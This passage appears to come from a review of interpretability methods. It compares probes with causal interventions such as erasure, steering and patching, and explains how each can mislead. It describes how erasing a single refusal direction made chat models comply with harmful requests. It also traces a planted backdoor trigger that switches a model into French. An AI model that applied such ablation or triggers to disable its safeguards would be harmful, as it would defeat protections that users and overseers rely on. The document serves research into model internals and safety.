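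Pohl et al. (2026) distinguish four kinds of evidence about a neural response: that it is sensitive to a feature, specific to that feature, invariant to other features, and functional, meaning that the brain uses it downstream. An AUC measures sensitivity, and tests for confounds address specificity and invariance, but neither shows that a response is functional.

### Syntax probes in 32 models

If models use the grammatical information that probes find, one might expect models with more accurate probes to handle grammar better. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, tested this on 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters. One of their probes transforms the activations so that the distance between two words approximates the number of links between them in the sentence's grammatical tree. Its score is the share of the tree's links it recovers.

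The measure of behaviour was BLiMP, a benchmark with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. The sentences in a pair differ in one point of grammar, such as "The keys are here" and "The keys is here". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability.

A model whose probe recovered 10 percentage points more links got only about 1.3 points more pairs right, and the relationship wasn't significant (p = 0.117). Two other syntax probes predicted the number of correct pairs no better. Of 13 grammatical phenomena, only anaphor agreement (matching words such as "himself" to the right noun) gave a significant correlation. Agarwal and colleagues are cautious even about that one, because a control probe trained on word meanings correlated strongly with a task on irregular word forms.

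They also checked whether the probe found the link that mattered, such as the one between subject and verb, in single sentences from some of the hardest sets. The probe's success or failure on the link matched the model's on the pair only 40–60% of the time. If a model gets half the pairs right, the two results would match 50% of the time by chance, however many links the probe finds.

The study shows that a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to grammatical performance, but its comparison of 32 models doesn't rule out a moderate relationship between the two. The reported fit implies a correlation of about 0.28, with a 95% interval from about −0.07 to 0.57. All 32 models might also use their grammatical information and differ mainly in how easily a linear probe can extract it. Testing whether any one model uses the information requires an intervention.

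### Three interventions

Erasure removes a direction from the activations. Let $w$ be the probe direction, scaled to length 1. While the model processes a prompt, the researcher replaces the activation $h$ at a chosen layer with

$$h' = h - (w^\top h)\,w$$

and lets the later layers continue from $h'$. The new activation has a component of zero along $w$. If the model now lies less often, the component was necessary for some of its lies. Zero may be an unusual value for a model whose activations average, say, 20 along $w$. In that case the researcher can set the component to its average $m$ by subtracting $(w^\top h - m)\,w$.

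Steering adds the direction, usually at several strengths $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + \alpha w .$$

If adding the direction makes the model lie in response to prompts it would normally answer honestly, the direction is sufficient to produce lies. Erasing the direction tests whether it is necessary, and a direction can pass one test and fail the other. For example, if a model has two separate mechanisms for lying, activating either may be enough to make it lie, but erasing only one may have no effect.

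Patching copies an activation from one run into another. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, used it on Gaperon-8B, a model that switches from English to French after a three-word Latin phrase. Its developers had planted this trigger during training. The procedure takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model processes an English prompt with the trigger, and the researcher saves the activations.
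2. In the corrupt run, the researcher replaces the embeddings of the trigger with noise, and the model stays in English.
3. In the patched run, the researcher repeats the corrupt run but inserts one saved activation from the clean run.

The outcome is the logit difference (LD), the average score of a set of French tokens minus that of a set of English ones. The effect of the patch is then

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}}-\mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupt}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}}-\mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupt}}}\times 100\% .$$

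Typical values were 5.5 for the clean run and −0.9 for the corrupt run. A patch that raised the difference to 3.1 would have a recovery of 4.0/6.4, or about 62%.

Patching tests mediation, which is whether the effect of an input passes through a particular part of the model. Jin and Rinard use umbrellas as an example. People carry umbrellas on rainy days partly because they have seen the forecast. If someone makes the forecast show sun on those days, the resulting drop in umbrellas measures how much of rain's effect passes through the forecast. Patching intervenes on an activation in the same way.

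| Intervention | Claim it tests | Result that would support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing a direction | Necessity | The behaviour becomes rarer |
| Adding a direction | Sufficiency | The behaviour appears where it was absent |
| Patching an activation | Mediation | The behaviour follows the copied activation |

### Controls

Any large enough change to the activations can alter behaviour, so each intervention needs a control. For steering, the control is usually to add random directions of the same length. Sahoo and colleagues added a reasoning direction that did not clearly beat such controls.

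Erasing a random direction can be too weak a control for erasing the probe direction. In 4,096 dimensions, erasing a random direction removes on average 1/4,096 of the activation's squared length. If the probe direction accounts for 5% of the squared length, erasing it removes about 200 times as much. A fairer control would remove a similar amount. Directions fitted to shuffled labels help because, like the probe direction, they tend to follow the high-variance dimensions of the data.

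Researchers also need to measure unrelated abilities. Suppose that erasing a direction reduces lies from 80% of answers to 30%, while a matched control leaves them at 78%. If the model's accuracy at arithmetic stays at 90%, this is good evidence of a specific effect. If it drops to 40%, the model may have become worse at producing coherent answers, including lies.

The result of patching can depend on how the researcher corrupts the input. Kulumba and colleagues found that random noise led to degenerate text, such as repeated characters or code fragments, in six of ten cases. When they replaced the trigger with common English words, recovery at layer 3 was 47%, compared with 1% with noise. In later layers, the results of the two methods differed by at most about 3 percentage points.

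### The refusal direction

The best-known positive case is a direction for refusing requests. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues computed this direction in 13 chat models by subtracting the average activation on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones. Erasing it at every layer and position made the models comply with most harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Scores on general tests of knowledge and mathematics hardly changed after the erasure, so general damage to the models doesn't explain their compliance. The researchers chose among candidate directions by their causal effects on validation prompts, whereas a probe study would normally choose the one with the highest AUC.

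Later work has qualified both the claim that refusal depends on a single direction and the interpretation of that direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner et al., 2025) found several independent directions that affect refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang et al., 2025) found that adding a refusal direction tended to make a model refuse without making it judge the request harmful, while a different direction changed that judgment. A probe trained on harmful and harmless prompts could detect either direction, since both vary with the label, so a direction can be mislabeled even if it has a strong causal effect.

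### Steering a model's verdicts

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, asked four models whether their own answers were correct. They computed the difference between the mean activations for correct and incorrect answers, then added it to the activations three quarters of the way through each model. One unit of steering was one standard deviation of the activations along that direction.

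| Direction added (Jang and colleagues) | "Yes" means correct | "A" means correct | "B" means correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct minus incorrect answers | 2.39 | 1.30 | 0.46 |
| Fitted to shuffled labels | 0.0018 | 0.0014 | 0.0050 |
| Random | 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 0.0001 |

The numbers show how many logits one unit of steering added to the response meaning "correct", relative to the one meaning "incorrect". An increase of 2.39 logits multiplies the odds of "correct" by about 11. The effect was positive in all 14 combinations of model and dataset for the first two formats, and in 13 of the 14 for the third.

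Comparing the two letter formats shows that the direction does more than promote a particular token. The effect was 1.30 when "A" meant correct and 0.46 when "B" did, whereas a direction that only favoured "A" would have a negative effect in the second case. If the effects add up, these figures correspond to a push of 0.88 towards "correct" and 0.42 towards the letter "A". The results depend heavily on the layer. Halfway through the models, the effects were 0.61 and 0.49, which correspond to a push of only 0.06 towards "A". Near the end of the models, the effect was negative when "B" meant correct.

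The tiny numbers for random directions may be averages of signed effects, in which case opposite directions would cancel, as they do with AUCs, and the spread would be more informative. But the consistent sign across 14 combinations is hard to attribute to an arbitrary direction.

Steering also had a modest effect on the model's actual answers. Moving from one unit of steering against "correct" to one unit toward it raised the share of "correct" verdicts by 9.3 percentage points. The margin on most verdicts was evidently too wide for the steering to overcome.

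Jang and colleagues found a small set of directions, the expression subspace, that vary with the instructions for how to answer. They removed these from the probe direction and called what remained the isolated judgment, which their main result concerns. When the question changed from "correct?" to "incorrect?", the isolated judgment's AUROC for correctness was 0.802, compared with 0.650 for the original probe. But they steered with the original probe direction. At the last layer, about half of that direction's squared length lay inside the expression subspace, so the steering results don't show whether the isolated judgment affects the verdict. Jang and colleagues also say that they haven't broken the model's computation down into mechanisms.

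### Directions that restore a correct answer

A direction can also change behaviour where a probe detects nothing. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) had two models solve questions from 25 tasks by writing out their reasoning. They copied the activation at each token of the reasoning into a second run, where the model was prompted to answer immediately, and labelled each activation by whether this patch produced the correct answer. On average, 17% of patches succeeded in Llama 3.1 8B and 28% in Qwen 2.5 7B.

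Linear probes predicted whether a patch would succeed with an average AUROC of 0.84 in Llama and 0.80 in Qwen, on questions they hadn't seen. But tasks with a higher AUROC didn't tend to have more successful patches. The rank correlation between the two across tasks was −0.12 in Llama and −0.57 in Qwen, though Qwen's was only −0.14 without the six tasks that have two possible answers, such as yes or no.

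For each question, Mehrafarin and Konstas then built a direction by averaging the successful activations and subtracting half the average of the failed ones. Rotating the last activation of the prompt to point along this direction raised average accuracy from 46% to 85% in Llama and from 52% to 86% in Qwen. The clearest case of the directions working where the probe did not was Causal Judgement, a task about everyday cause and effect. Qwen's probe did little better than chance there, with an AUROC of 0.52, but the directions raised accuracy from 56% to 86%.

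These directions depend on knowing the correct answers, because the correct answer determines which patches count as successful. On a yes–no question, the direction may simply push towards "yes" whenever "yes" is correct. This could also help explain the weak probe, because an activation that pushes towards "yes" would succeed on some questions and fail on others, so no single direction could separate the two classes. It can't be the whole explanation, since probes on two other tasks with two possible answers had AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.78.

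When Mehrafarin and Konstas averaged the directions over a task, accuracy was 46% in Llama and 50% in Qwen, no better than without intervention. The results show that changing an activation can produce the right answer, but they don't show a general direction for solving problems.

### A signal that language probes missed

Kulumba and colleagues found a case in which probes missed a property the model was using. They trained probes at every layer of Gaperon to distinguish French from English, using 30 pairs of sentences. The probes recognised ordinary French text at every layer. On English prompts that ended in the trigger, they gave French a probability near zero through most of the middle and later layers, even though the model was about to write French. The probability rose to about 1 only at the last layer.

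The trigger's signal was still present in those layers. Corrupting the activation at the last token, at any single layer, removed about 95% of the preference for French. This effect is not very specific to the trigger, because the model computes its next token from that position, so corrupting it in a late layer would disrupt almost any output. Kulumba and colleagues saw some nonsensical text but didn't measure the damage systematically. The opposite patch is better evidence. Restoring the clean activation at that position in a corrupt run brought back most of the preference for French from about layer 7 onward.

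Language probes did not detect the signal, but other probes might have, such as one trained to tell triggered prompts from prompts with the same tokens in scrambled order. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the signal lies at right angles to the model's normal direction for French. They acknowledge that this direction is poorly defined between layers 16 and 29, so the claim is uncertain there. A low probe score shows only that one kind of information is hard to decode, and the model may be using another kind to produce the same behaviour.

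### How interventions can mislead

Erasing a probe's direction differs from erasing the concept the probe is named after. Kumar, Tan and Sharma, in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, discuss a classifier that predicts a person's profession from activations that also contain gender. Suppose the first coordinate represents gender, the second profession, and the classifier uses only the second. If gender and profession are correlated in the training data, a gender probe may learn the direction (0.8, 0.6).

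Two people with the same profession and different genders have activations (2, 1) and (−2, 1), where the first coordinate represents gender and the second represents profession. Erasing the probe direction changes these to (0.24, −0.32) and (−1.2, 1.6). The first person's profession coordinate has changed sign, so the classifier now gets that person wrong. The classifier wasn't using gender, but a researcher might conclude from this error that it was. The erasure also leaves the gender coordinates different and makes the profession coordinate depend on gender.

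Kumar and colleagues proved that a probe can use features correlated with a concept even when the concept's own coordinates predict it perfectly. A probe that maximises the margin between classes will do this if the correlated feature helps classify the examples closest to the boundary. They then tested a method that repeatedly trains a probe and erases the direction it finds. They applied it to classifiers they had trained not to use the concept. Erasing the concept should have made no difference, but on a dataset of sentence pairs, accuracy fell to chance whenever the concept was correlated with the task.

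Repeated erasure does more damage than removing one direction, but even the first step can cause the same problem. Researchers can check for it by balancing the concept against the task in the probe's training data. They can also train new probes after the erasure, for both the concept and other properties that should have survived.

Erasing a direction can also have little effect even when the model uses it. Different probe directions can have the same AUC, so removing one may leave the model with another. Later components can compensate too, and Hu and colleagues cite evidence that this happens in language models after researchers remove attention heads, to a degree that varies between inputs. They also describe the opposite error in zebra finches. Temporarily silencing a brain region stopped normal singing at once, but the birds recovered after permanent damage to the same region. The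 silencing had disrupted other circuits downstream, so its immediate effect exaggerated the region's own contribution.

Patching and steering can work through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Suppose an activation has three coordinates, equal to (−1, 0, −1) for honest answers and (1, 0, 1) for lies. The model's output is the sum of the second and third coordinates, so in normal use only the third matters. A probe along (1, 1, 0) separates the classes perfectly because of the first coordinate. Copying the component along this direction from a lie into an honest answer changes (−1, 0, −1) to (0, 1, −1). The output rises from −1 to 0, a 50% recovery of the lie's output of 1. The whole rise comes from the second coordinate, which is always 0 in normal use.

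Mehrafarin and Konstas's patches could have a similar problem, since they move an activation from the middle of a chain of reasoning to the end of a different prompt. A successful patch shows that the activation can produce the right answer there, but not that it contributed to the answer in the original run. To reduce the risk, researchers can patch between matched prompts, check that the patched activations resemble normal ones, and test whether the effect passes through the components that are active in ordinary runs.

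### From a causal direction to a mechanism

Hu and colleagues distinguish causal relevance from causal role. An intervention can show that a direction is relevant to lying, but the same result could arise if the direction carries the decision to lie, lowers the model's confidence in the truth, or makes the model follow instructions less closely. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to state what the direction is supposed to do and predict which other quantities should and should not change. For example, changing a direction that carries only the decision to lie should change the answer but leave the model's memory of the correct fact intact.

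Researchers also need to find which components write the signal, which read it, and how these depend on one another. Hu and colleagues give an example from a part of the mouse brain that prepares movements. When researchers briefly silenced this region in one hemisphere, its normal activity recovered quickly, but when they silenced it in both, the activity didn't recover before the movement was due. They needed both interventions to show that each hemisphere can maintain the movement plan and help restore it in the other.

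Of these studies, the one on the French trigger comes closest to describing a mechanism. Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 gather information about the trigger at the last token, and no single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect. The signal then passes through the middle layers, and the MLP in the last layer converts it into a preference for French. Patching that MLP alone gave 62% recovery.

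The account also fits how the trigger responds to reordering. Five of the six orders of the three words worked at least 96% of the time, but scrambling the tokens across the words mostly stopped it from working. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the early heads first assemble each word from its tokens and then add the words together, so word order hardly matters. They couldn't determine the role of the attention at layer 17, which had an average effect of 22% that varied widely between prompts. They also studied only one model, so the same trigger might work through different layers, or in a different way, in another model.
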